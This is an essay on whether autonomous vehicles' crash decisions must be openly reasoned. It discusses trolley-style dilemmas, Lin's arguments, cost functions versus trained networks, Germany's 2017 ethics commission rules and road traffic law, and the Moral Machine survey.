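# Must Machine Moral Decisions Be Openly Reasoned, and How Do They Compare with Human Intuition?

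## The two questions and the terms they need

Software now makes many choices that people used to make, such as which patient gets an organ, who gets credit, and how a car behaves in the last second before a crash. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, such a choice. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about what the people behind these systems owe to the people they affect, and in particular about whether a good result is enough. Self-driving car crashes became the standard example. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) asked carmakers to explain in advance the reasoning behind any program that could decide who lives.

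Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, described one such crash in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) and called it the tunnel problem. A driverless car is carrying one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car must either go straight on and kill the child or steer into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

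Suppose the car hits the wall, and that this was the right thing to do. The passenger's family will still want to know why it did so. If the manufacturer has no answer, or keeps its answer secret, the family seems to have a complaint even though the car made the right decision. The question of openness is whether that complaint is justified, and so whether the reasons for a decision must be open even when the decision is right.

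A separate question is whether a machine's choice is worse than a person's when the machine reasoned no more than the person did. A human driver in the same car, with about a second to react, would either swerve or not, and afterwards she probably couldn't say why. Few people would blame her. Someone could answer yes to the question of openness and no to this one, holding that designers owe the public their reasons and also that a car that acts without reasons is no worse than a startled driver.

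Millar himself was mostly interested in who should decide. He thought designers could settle the tunnel problem only arbitrarily, because it has no right answer. A choice is arbitrary if nobody can give a reason for it, whether or not chance was involved. He proposed that in serious cases the car should follow its user's stated preference, just as doctors leave end-of-life decisions to the patient. The analogy is imperfect because a patient who refuses resuscitation decides about her own life, while a passenger who tells the car never to swerve is also deciding about the child's.

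### The trolley problem and the theories behind it

Millar's case is a variation on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch and send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Many people accept the switch and reject the push, although each kills one person and saves five. Nyholm (2023) explains in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers such as Judith Thomson and Frances Kamm use "trolley problem" to mean the puzzle of why some ways of killing a few people to save a larger number are permissible and others are not.

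Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. A simple version has trouble distinguishing the switch from the push. Nonconsequentialist, or deontological, views hold that other things matter too, such as whether one kills or merely lets die, what rights the victim has, and who created the danger. In the tunnel one person dies either way, so a consequentialist has to consider something other than the number of deaths, perhaps the years of life each person has left. A nonconsequentialist might ask who created the danger, the child who ran out or the passenger who brought a heavy machine onto the road.

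Real crashes differ from trolley cases in ways that Nyholm thinks are important. Trolley cases fix the outcomes in advance, whereas a programmer has only probabilities and rough guesses about injury. Philosophy teachers also tell students to set aside who would go to jail, which nobody can do after a real crash. Nyholm reports the philosopher Geoff Keeling's reply that trolley cases are idealizations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and that people use them to clarify priorities, not to predict traffic. The artificial case is useful at least for the question of openness, because we have to stipulate that the outcome was right before we can ask whether designers owe anything more.

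### Four things that people run together

A person who calls a decision "right" or "well reasoned" may mean that it turned out well, that there were good reasons for it, that those reasons produced it, or that other people can inspect those reasons. A decision can have any one of these properties without the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses a tax on sugary drinks to distinguish two of them, and the same example can be extended to distinguish all four.

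Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks on a whim, with no evidence about how price affects what children drink, and child obesity then falls. The outcome is right, but the government had no good reason to expect it.

The ministers might instead have solid evidence that the tax will reduce obesity, but pass it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. In this case, which is the encyclopedia's own example, good reasons for the tax exist, but the government did not act on them.

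Finally, suppose the ministers really do act to reduce obesity, but they debate the tax in a closed meeting and publish nothing. Good reasons led to the tax, but no outsider can check them. A citizen can't tell this government from the one with the shares, which is a large part of the case for making reasons public.

In philosophy, a normative reason is a consideration that favours an act, and a motivating reason is the consideration a person acted on. Derek Parfit uses one example to show that each can exist without the other. A man jumps into a canal because of a false belief, so he has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If he has also failed to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but he does not act on it.

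The example of the whim depends on a disputed point. Objectivists hold that a person's reasons depend only on the facts, whether or not she knows them, so on their view the ministers had a good reason but didn't know it. Perspectivists hold that a person's reasons depend partly on what she knows and believes. The perspectivist view suits designers better, because they commit themselves before the facts of any particular crash exist, and on this view they are answerable only for what they could have known.

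Software raises a further difficulty because it is doubtful that a car has motives. The encyclopedia describes a third kind of reason that helps here, the explanatory reason, which explains an act but isn't what the agent had in mind. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, but his belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing. For a machine, we can ask the explanatory question alone, such as whether the child's presence figured in the computation that led to the swerve, without deciding whether the car cared about the child.

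The justification of a decision is the set of considerations that show it to be right or acceptable, whatever produced it. Transparency is access to how a system reaches its outputs. A company can provide one without the other. Its lawyers can justify a swerve that nobody planned, and its engineers can publish the full code of a program whose priorities are indefensible. A faithful explanation reports what produced the decision. Confabulation is sincerely giving a reason that did not produce it, which psychologists have documented in people. A decision is openly reasoned when whoever made it acted for reasons that they state and that others can examine and challenge, though the decision may still be wrong.

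### Reasoning beforehand and reasoning in the moment

A human driver has one chance to reason about a crash, and it lasts a second or two. For a driving program, reasoning happens at two stages. The designers reason months or years ahead, and the program then computes many times a second as it drives, using what the designers gave it. "Designer" here means whoever sets a system's goals, weights, training data and limits, including the company and any public body that commissions the work. Lin emphasizes the designers' extra time. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* also places the duty on designers. It calls it absurd to say that a vehicle has a moral obligation not to kill, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

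The quality of the reasoning can differ between the two occasions. A program may compare hundreds of paths in an instant using priorities that nobody discussed, or a committee may spend a year debating a rule so simple that the car has almost nothing to compute.

In many driving programs the link between the two is a cost function, a formula that gives each possible action a number for its expected harm or cost, so that the system can pick the action with the lowest number. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one such program. It generates many candidate paths from the car's present position. For each path and each nearby road user, it calculates the risk by multiplying the estimated probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. In ordinary driving it also adds penalties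 for slow progress and discomfort. The car follows the path with the lowest total for one time step, and then the program repeats the process.

The formula has to specify whose risk it counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives three versions: an egoistic cost that includes only the risk to the car itself, an altruistic cost that includes only the risk to others, and a collective cost that averages the two. In an invented example, a cyclist wobbles into the lane, too close for the car to brake in time. Going straight carries a 2 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.8 to the cyclist, a risk of 0.016, and no risk to the passenger. Steering onto the verge carries a 10 per cent chance of hitting a post with harm 0.1 to the passenger, a risk of 0.010, and no risk to the cyclist. The egoistic cost is 0 for going straight and 0.010 for the verge, so the car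 goes straight. The altruistic cost is 0.016 for going straight and 0 for the verge, so the car takes the verge. The collective cost is 0.008 for going straight and 0.005 for the verge, so the car again takes the verge. Anyone who has the formula and the estimates can redo the calculation after a crash and see what determined the car's action.

A trained network has no line of code that sets how much a cyclist's risk weighs against a passenger's. Engineers show it many examples, often of human driving, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the behaviour they want. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the appeal of this method in a 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. In his example, a car could avoid a puddle by crossing briefly into an empty oncoming lane. Most people can see at once that this is fine, yet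 Elluswamy thinks it very hard to express as a number, because the importance of avoiding a splash relative to the risk of the wrong lane changes with every scene. Tesla therefore uses a single network that takes in camera images and produces the car's next action. Elluswamy called choices like the one about the puddle "mini-trolley problems", as Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported, and said that the network learns human values from human data. These reasons for the method don't explain why a car makes a particular swerve.

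Engineers can still investigate a network afterwards. Elluswamy described replaying old failures through newer versions and asking the network in plain language why it did something. But he said that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary. The network's explanation is another output, and we would need separate evidence to show that it faithfully describes why the network acted.

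According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), written rules are easy to interpret but work poorly in situations their authors did not foresee, while learned planners are flexible but contain no explicit traffic law. Many systems combine the two. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists some that rate candidate paths with a learned scoring function and others that check a network's plan against handwritten rules. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a trained model to propose paths and a separate layer to check each one against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this checking layer is also AI-based, so even the part of the car that enforces the rules may not be a list an outsider could read.

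### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often describe human thought as two processes, one fast, automatic and often emotional, the other slow, deliberate and effortful. Daniel Kahneman popularised the labels System 1 and System 2 for them. Joshua Greene and colleagues applied this distinction to moral judgement, where a quick feeling that something is wrong can compete with a slower weighing of results. An intuition is a judgement that comes quickly and without conscious reasoning. A reflex is a bodily response, such as braking or swerving, that comes before any judgement can form. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that human drivers act mostly by instinct and do not calculate risks, but they do not see this as an argument against putting ethics into software.

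Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) borrows the terms "fast" and "slow". The fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and the slow one is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together. The slow component might flag a burning vehicle ahead and prompt the car to turn round even though the lane is clear. Speed does not determine whether reasoning is open, because a system can keep slow reasoning private or act quickly on a rule published years before.

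A lottery is a deliberate use of chance, with known odds, to choose between people. It doesn't fit either speed of thinking, because people can take as long as they like to decide whether to hold one, while the draw itself involves no thought.

| Kind of choice | Who reasons | When | What others can inspect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The designers, who set the formula and its weights | Months or years ahead; the program only computes in the moment | The rule, the weights and the recorded numbers |
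| Trained network | The designers, about goals, data and limits; nobody writes out the single choice | Before and during training | Training data, logs, replays, and explanations that may not be faithful |
| Lottery | The designers, about whether to use chance and at what odds | Ahead of the draw | The odds and the record of the draw, but no reason why this person lost |
| Human intuition | The person, without conscious steps | In the moment | The person's own account, which may be confabulation |
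| Human reflex | Nobody | No time for it | Physical traces such as skid marks and braking data |

The last column assumes that whoever holds the records will release them. Outsiders may learn less about a written rule that a company keeps secret than about a rival's network whose logs and test results are public.

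## The girl and the grandmother: why designers are asked for their reasons

Lin begins his chapter with a car that has to hit at least one of two people. If it swerves left it will kill an eight-year-old girl, if it swerves right it will kill an eighty-year-old grandmother, and if it doesn't swerve it will kill both. So it seems that it ought to swerve, and Lin asks which way you would program it to go.

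Many people would spare the girl because she has most of her life ahead of her, and the grandmother might well volunteer if asked. But the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, pledges not to discriminate by age, and German law later banned weighing age in such crashes. Lin points out that having a reason to prefer someone doesn't make the preference legitimate. A film director can turn down adults for a child's part because age is relevant to the role, but it is much less clear that age is relevant to whom a car should hit.

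A worse reason to hit the girl would be that she is lighter, which matters if the manufacturer cares most about its own passengers. A bystander who saw the car hit her couldn't tell whether it had followed that rule or picked a side at random. Lin also finds a random choice troubling, because it ignores whatever reasons there are.

### From defensible answers to a duty to explain

Lin spreads his argument over several examples. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

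1. Some crash dilemmas have more than one answer that a reasonable person could defend.
2. When several answers are defensible, what recommends one over the others is how well someone can defend it.
3. A startled driver has neither the time nor the information to work out a defence, so we excuse her if she reacts badly.
4. Designers decide months or years ahead, under no real time pressure.
5. So designers can't use the driver's excuse, and they have to make better decisions than she would.
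6. So they should explain and debate, in advance, the reasoning behind any program that could decide who lives.

To support the first premise, Lin adapts the trolley problem. You are driving your car yourself, not paying attention, and are about to run over five pedestrians. The crash-avoidance system takes over the steering and swerves, killing one pedestrian off to the side. The manufacturer has therefore killed one person, whereas it would arguably have let five die if the system had done nothing. Lin thinks either design is defensible, and he cares less about the answer than about the deliberation that leads to it. He calls this "showing one's math".

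Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, made a point similar to the fifth step when he said that a self-driving car would make an unsympathetic defendant (Fortune, 2015). He argued that it couldn't claim it didn't see, because it has 17 cameras, or that it didn't know what it was thinking, because its code can be read. The point about code applies better to a written rule than to a trained network.

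The last step is weak. The first five establish that designers must have good reasons, but not that they must share them. A manufacturer could hire philosophers, argue in private for a year, and settle on a policy that it could defend in court if necessary. Lin often presents publication as merely prudent, because customers and the press will be more forgiving and a company that ignored ethics might lose a negligence suit. A company that expected to get away with silence would have no such reason to publish. A duty to publish requires a further premise, and Lin's examples suggest two candidates. One is that outsiders can find mistakes that insiders miss, and the other is that people who bear a risk are entitled to know about it.

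### The school bus and a slip in the sum

In another example, your car is driving you along a narrow cliff road when a school bus comes round the corner, partly in your lane. The bus holds 28 children and a driver. Your car can brake and hit the bus, which endangers all 30 of you, or drive off the cliff, which is certain to kill you but nobody else.

A simple consequentialist compares expected deaths, the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's chance of dying. Lin supposes the chance is one in three if the car hits the bus. Hitting the bus would then cause 30 × 1/3 = 10 expected deaths and driving off the cliff would cause 1, so the car should drive off the cliff.

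Lin then replaces the bus with a car carrying five people, so six people, including you, are at risk in a crash. He calls the odds of death "the same" as before but writes them as one in ten. That gives 6 × 1/10 = 0.6 expected deaths, fewer than the one death if your car drives off the cliff, so he concludes that it should stay on the road and crash. But the odds in the bus case were one in three, which would give 6 × 1/3 = 2 expected deaths, so by the same rule your car should drive off the cliff.

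| Each person's odds of dying in the collision | Expected deaths, bus (30 people) | Expected deaths, car (6 people) | Deaths if your car leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |

The slip does not seriously weaken Lin's point. He gets the two verdicts he wanted if both collisions carry odds of one in ten, or any other shared odds between one in 30 and one in six. He states the one-in-six threshold himself. But a car that ran this calculation with the wrong figure would have driven into five people when the principle behind its program required the opposite.

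If Lin had printed only his verdicts, to leave the road for the bus but stay on it for the car, nobody would have had grounds to object. They look sensible together, since a bus holds more people. Because he also printed the odds and the multiplication, readers can find the error and see how to repair it. This is a large part of the value of open reasoning. This kind of error is easy to find, though. Readers can't tell from the calculation whether one in three is realistic, or whether expected deaths are the right thing to count, but they can see that Lin has assumed both. Somebody also has to check the reasoning, and this error made it into a published book.

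### The passenger whom nobody told

In the bus example, Lin finds the lack of consent more striking than the arithmetic. If you had been driving and had time to think, you might have chosen the cliff yourself. It is different when a machine chooses it and you never agreed or knew that it could. Lin calls the sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not". By his figures, you would have a two-in-three chance of surviving if the car hit the bus, and the car gives up that chance on your behalf.

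Suppose that consequentialism is true and the car has calculated the consequences correctly. The passenger can still complain that the manufacturer didn't tell her what the car might do to her. A surgeon wrongs a patient in much the same way by performing the right operation without her consent. So on Lin's view, a correct decision is not enough, at least when the person it harms could have been asked beforehand.

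That condition matters because most of the people at risk can't be asked. A buyer who learns the policy can choose a different car, but the children on the bus have no such option. Lin wants manufacturers to educate the wider public as well, so that people know they could become victims without ever riding in a driverless car. But a pedestrian who has read the policy has not agreed to it. In *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, a press interview reposted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Lin conceded that setting expectations would probably not solve the whole problem. Publishing the policy does give bystanders a chance to object and press for a different rule, which is much less than consent but more than a secret rule would allow.

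### Does a programmed harm amount to premeditation?

In another of Lin's examples, your car is waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit you from behind, which might give you whiplash. Your car has a rule to get out of the way of a collision when it safely can, so it turns right, and the truck drives through the gap and kills two of the children. A human driver might have done the same in a panic, but the programmer wrote the cost function at least a year earlier. Here Lin argues more harshly that a court could treat the programmer's work as premeditated homicide if she foresaw such deaths, or as gross negligence if she didn't.

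He has repeated the claim in interviews. In Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?* he compared the difference to that between manslaughter and murder. He applies the claim to learning algorithms as well as handwritten rules. An abstract for a talk he gave through Santa Clara University describes the algorithms' decisions as seeming premeditated in a way that a bad human reflex does not.

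The comparison with murder goes too far. The programmer doesn't want anyone dead, and she can't know who will be at the intersection. Lin's two options also omit a third possibility, that the programmer foresaw her rule would occasionally expose someone to harm and kept it because every alternative she tried hurt more people. Regulators approve vaccines with rare fatal side effects on the same basis. She differs from a negligent programmer because she considered the risk and had a reason to accept it, and the best evidence of that is a record she made before the crash. So forethought does increase what designers have to answer for.

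Criminal law is not well suited to the claim anyway. The Daily Journal's *No box for robot* (2026) explains that when a driverless car breaks a traffic law in California, the violation goes to the manufacturer's regulator, but homicide still requires a mind. The car has no mind, and although its designers do, a prosecutor would have to show what a particular member of a large team knew or intended.

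### Are crash dilemmas too unreal to guide design?

Rarity alone is a poor reason to dismiss cases like Lin's, though plenty of engineers and some philosophers think such cases happen too rarely to deserve attention. A blog post, Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, cites a calculation by Samuel Schwartz: if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, a dilemma that arises once in 12 billion miles still arises about 1,000 times a year. Himmelreich (2018), one of the main critics of trolley cases, also rejects the argument from rarity in *Never Mind the Trolley*. He says that such crashes will happen sooner or later, and that engineers have to program the cars to do something when they do.

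Himmelreich's own objection is that the cases may be physically incoherent. A dilemma requires that the car can't avoid a crash but has enough control to choose whom it hits. In the tunnel case, a car at low speed has time to choose, but hitting the wall would only injure the passenger while hitting the pedestrian might kill her, so the harms are no longer equal. At a speed high enough for the wall to kill the passenger, the car probably can't steer well enough to choose. If the crash comes from a breakdown, the steering may well have failed too. Himmelreich says only that the two assumptions might conflict, because whether they do depends on engineering facts.

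This objection is stronger against the tunnel case than against the girl and the grandmother. Lin's two victims are both on foot, and a car can kill a pedestrian at speeds that its own passenger would easily survive. There could well be a range of speeds at which the harms are equal and the steering still works. One might reply that the car should just brake, and Nyholm reports an argument by the philosopher Rebecca Davnall that braking hard is always safer than swerving for a car in working order. Lin disagrees, because hard braking can be more dangerous on a wet road or with a truck close behind. But if Davnall is right, "always brake" is a crash policy with a stated reason, and a manufacturer could publish it now.

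In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends the use of trolley cases even assuming they never occur. He thinks they test principles that designers would otherwise take for granted, such as that a car should always do whatever causes the least harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will slide into the crowd and the pedestrians will die. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him and save them. The least-harm principle requires the car to ram him, but Keeling thinks it is surely permissible for the car to brake. If so, a cost function that counts only harm omits something morally relevant.

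He also has an answer to the complaint that real crashes involve risk while trolley cases involve certainty. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, the car should choose the act with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

where cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of confidence that the world is in state ωᵢ (say, that a pedestrian is about to step out), and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the act would bring about in that state. Risk enters through cr, whereas invented cases help us to work out u. In the bus example, the one-in-three odds belong to cr, and engineers could correct them with crash data. The decision to count every death equally, whoever caused the crash, belongs to u, and no amount of crash data would correct it.

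I think this reply is mostly right, but it assumes that we can put a number on everything that matters.

Someone who believes that killing is always forbidden still has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing is forbidden, and a case with certain outcomes can't help her. Himmelreich raises this objection.

He would rather have designers study ordinary driving. Slowing down a lot before a crosswalk with poor visibility makes pedestrians safer but holds up traffic. One driver's habits have little effect overall, but a manufacturer's choice applies to all its cars at every crosswalk. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise treats braking, following distance and the passing of cyclists as moral choices about how much risk each road user bears. Lin does not dispute this. In Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, he calls the trolley problem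 a great teaching tool for engineers but warns that its fame can keep them from considering other dilemmas.

Everyday cases make the demand for reasons more pressing. Himmelreich cites studies in which human drivers' willingness to yield varied with the pedestrian's age and race, so a car that learns from human driving may pick up the same habits. He also notes that American courts set damages partly by the victim's lost income, which gives manufacturers a financial incentive to take more care around richer people. A company is unlikely to disclose that its cars behave in either way, and a pedestrian would have a hard time telling by watching them.

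When people disagree about morality, Lin wants designers to defend an answer, while Himmelreich thinks that a society with deep disagreements needs a political compromise. Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept the rules, but argues that acceptance isn't enough, because the public could accept an immoral rule. Under any of these views, someone has to publish the proposed rules and the arguments for them before the public can accept or bargain over them.

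### Designers who train a car instead of instructing it

Lin writes as if a programmer decides what the car will do to the girl. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that with machine learning nobody makes that decision. They compare machine learning to training a dog. A trainer can't wire the dog's brain to respond to "sit", so she sets up situations, rewards the right behaviour, and hopes it carries over to new ones. Designers similarly choose the examples and the rewards, and the resulting program responds in every crash, including those nobody considered.

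They imagine two programmers on one team. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving, because unavoidable crashes are so rare. The other wants crashes to make up half of the training data, because getting them right is so important. The first replies that so much crash training could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and might even get it into more crashes. If she is correct and both want to save as many lives as possible, they should leave the crash dilemmas out. The finished car may occasionally veer into five people to avoid one, but it will still save the most lives overall.

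So a verdict about a single crash doesn't translate directly into an instruction for the car. Keeling accepts a version of this objection and considers it decisive against crash algorithms written by philosophers, such as Derek Leben's rule that the car should pick the action whose worst-off person has the best chance of survival. But he distinguishes a procedure for making decisions from an account of what makes them right. Designers can use the account when they choose training data and test the results, even if the car never applies it.

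Lin's demand survives the objection, but it now applies to the choice of training regime. Basl and Behrends describe that choice as an ethical decision, and the two programmers' argument about it is the sort that Lin wants manufacturers to have in public. It depends on a factual claim, that crash training makes ordinary driving worse, which outside engineers could test. Lin has made a similar point about carmakers who deny that ethics concerns them. In Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, he says that they make ethical judgement calls all the time, for instance about which objects the car will "see".

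Designers can train for crashes, so leaving them out is also a choice. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a system that learns from people's preferences between outcomes, and tests it on 200 collision scenarios that people had labelled. A designer who used it could say that the car follows human preferences, but not what reasons people had for those preferences, or whether they had any.

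If the car's behavior was trained, the grandmother's family may not get the explanation they want. They want to know why the car hit her and not the girl, and the answer may be that nobody decided this, and that deciding it would have led to more deaths elsewhere. That is a reason for the policy, but not for hitting her instead of the girl.

### What openness may cost

In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer at the Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, and gave some arguments for this. According to Nyholm, there was an outcry, and von Hugo eventually said that the interviewer had taken his remarks out of context and that Mercedes had not made up its mind. The episode counts against Lin's hope that people will be more forgiving if companies explain themselves in advance. Von Hugo understandably expected a better reception,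 since surveys have found that people want their own car to protect them. But they also want other people's cars to minimise total harm, so almost any honest announcement will upset somebody.

Some critics think the whole discussion does damage. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warns that talk of trolley problems could lead the public to believe that cars target certain kinds of people, and that vivid risks draw attention away from the much larger risk of ordinary accidents. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, direct the complaint at a website that asked millions of visitors whom a car should kill in cartoon crashes. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers and this kind of talk delays them, people will die in crashes that the cars would have prevented.

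That is a serious drawback, though its size depends on how much delay the talk causes, which neither piece of evidence establishes. It is also a better argument against cartoon dilemmas than against published reasons, because a manufacturer can explain how it trades off risks without asking anyone to choose between a baby and a pensioner. Silence doesn't end the discussion either, since Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, was still asking in November 2026 what robotaxis will do when conditions stop being normal. The Mercedes episode suggests a more practical difficulty, that the first company to speak takes all the criticism. A law requiring every manufacturer to publish its policy would remove that disadvantage.

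The other worry, which Lin raises himself, is that people will exploit a policy once they know it. If drivers know that a driverless car will always brake or swerve for them, they may cut in front of it. In his most awkward example, a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm, because that rider is more likely to survive. But if riders learn of this rule, some may stop wearing helmets.

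Secrecy wouldn't do much to stop drivers from cutting in, because they can learn how the cars behave by watching them. With the helmet rule, crashes are too rare for riders to work out the pattern, so secrecy might prevent some harm, but only by keeping careful riders from knowing that their helmets make them targets. A designer who can defend a rule only while the people it endangers don't know about it should probably look for another. She might have the car ignore helmets, accepting somewhat higher expected harm in the rare crash so that she can explain the rule to both riders.

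## The German crash rule and the Munich driving algorithm: reasons written in advance

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed fourteen experts to write down crash rules, which has to happen before anyone can explain the rules to the people they endanger. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, led the group. The others included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national motorists' club and the consumer federation. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules and its arguments for them in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*.

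Under the rules, designers should first make cars drive so defensively that dilemmas hardly ever arise. If a crash is unavoidable, Rule 7 requires the car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. If people will be injured whatever the car does, Rule 9 forbids it to distinguish between them by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and nobody may "offset" victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable. People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

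### The commission's reasons

The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would treat the innocent people on board as mere instruments for saving others. The commission admitted that lawyers and philosophers dispute this, but thought lawmakers should respect it.

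The judgment also seems to rule out programming a car to hit one person instead of five. The commission tries to avoid this conclusion by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few of the people who take it, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone's risk goes down. Suppose unavoidable crashes kill five in every million road users if cars ignore how many people they hit, and three in every million if cars minimise that number. Before any crash happens, each road user is better off with the second policy, including those it will kill. They can't easily complain that the policy used them for other people's benefit, because it was in their interest too when the designers adopted it.

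As a condition, the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". But a rule that favours the larger group mostly helps people who travel in groups, and a woman who cycles to work alone will never be in the larger group. Her risk may still fall, but by less than a bus passenger's. A rule to minimise injuries therefore probably fails the condition if we read it strictly. If the condition only requires that everybody gain something, designers would need accident data to show that solitary cyclists do.

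The commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different if everyone is already in danger and the only question is how many to save, but its members reported that they couldn't agree about this. Lin's girl and grandmother are in that position, since both will die if the car doesn't swerve. On the commission's tentative view, the car should swerve. Rule 9 forbids using age to choose between them, and the car has no other instruction about which way to turn. A lottery would be one way to choose without weighing one person against the other.

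In Rule 8 the commission is more sceptical, saying that nobody can program a real choice between lives in a way that is ethically beyond question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others has acted unlawfully, but a court may later decide that, given her circumstances, she isn't culpable. The commission thought that programmers couldn't readily turn this kind of judgment, made in hindsight, into a general rule.

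It was also uneasy about leaving such decisions to programmers even when they decide correctly. In its example, a car on a hillside must either drive over a cliff or head towards children playing on the road. Even if the programmer chose correctly, the passenger would have lost the power to decide about her own death. Publishing the reasons doesn't remove this objection, because somebody else would still have decided for her. The objection is weaker for the children, who wouldn't have had any say in a human driver's choice either.

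The commission's openness is most useful where its argument is weakest. Rule 7 could lead to deaths if, for instance, the damaged property is a road tanker or part of a region's power supply. The commission itself pointed this out, and explained that it preferred a simple rule that cars can follow and that works in most cases to a better rule that they can't yet follow. Critics can therefore debate whether that was the right choice without having to guess why the rule is so crude.

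### What parliament put into law

In 2021 parliament wrote part of this into the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Parliament left open whether the system may consider the number of lives at risk, the question that had divided the commission.

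The government explained the clause in its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It said that any rule about dilemmas has to respect the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It preferred a general rule that sets limits for programmers, because a list of particular dilemmas, each with its own answer, would always have gaps. It justified the ban on weighing personal characteristics mainly by referring to the commission.

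The rule and the reasons for it are therefore public. It is less clear whether manufacturers have to reason openly. The commission wanted guidance on programming to be public, as transparent as possible, and reviewed by an independent body. Under the act, a manufacturer must assess its car's risks, show the authorities how it did so, and include in the operating manual a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements. A pedestrian can't learn from that declaration how the car trades her risk against the passenger's.

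She is better placed after a crash, because the car's owner has to store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and an injured person can demand whatever data she needs for a legal claim. The required data includes the car's speed, position, acceleration and software version, but not the scores that the program gave to the paths it rejected. She would need those scores to find out why the car hit her.

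The act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the justice ministry) after the amendments of November 2023, still has the crash clause exactly as the government proposed it. In March 2026 parliament passed another amendment, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which covers digital driving licences and parking, among other things. The transport committee's changes to it do not alter the clause. Comenius Blog's *Top priority* (2024) reports that the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles also forbid discrimination by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable.

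The German clause has applied to few cars. In *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the German parliament's research service found that neither driverless cars nor cars that drive themselves under limited conditions were in significant use. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for cars with the limited feature, but announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering it because it was expensive and few customers wanted it.

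### What forty million answers can justify

While the commission was meeting, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were putting similar dilemmas to the public on a website called the Moral Machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). In each session, a visitor saw thirteen crashes in which a driverless car would kill somebody whether it stayed on course or swerved. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the victims were people or pets. Because they combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected visitors' choices.

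The Moral Machine experiment collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With the other features averaged out, participants spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries and stronger in a group that included most of Latin America. The results therefore agree with the German rule about animals and contradict the one about age.

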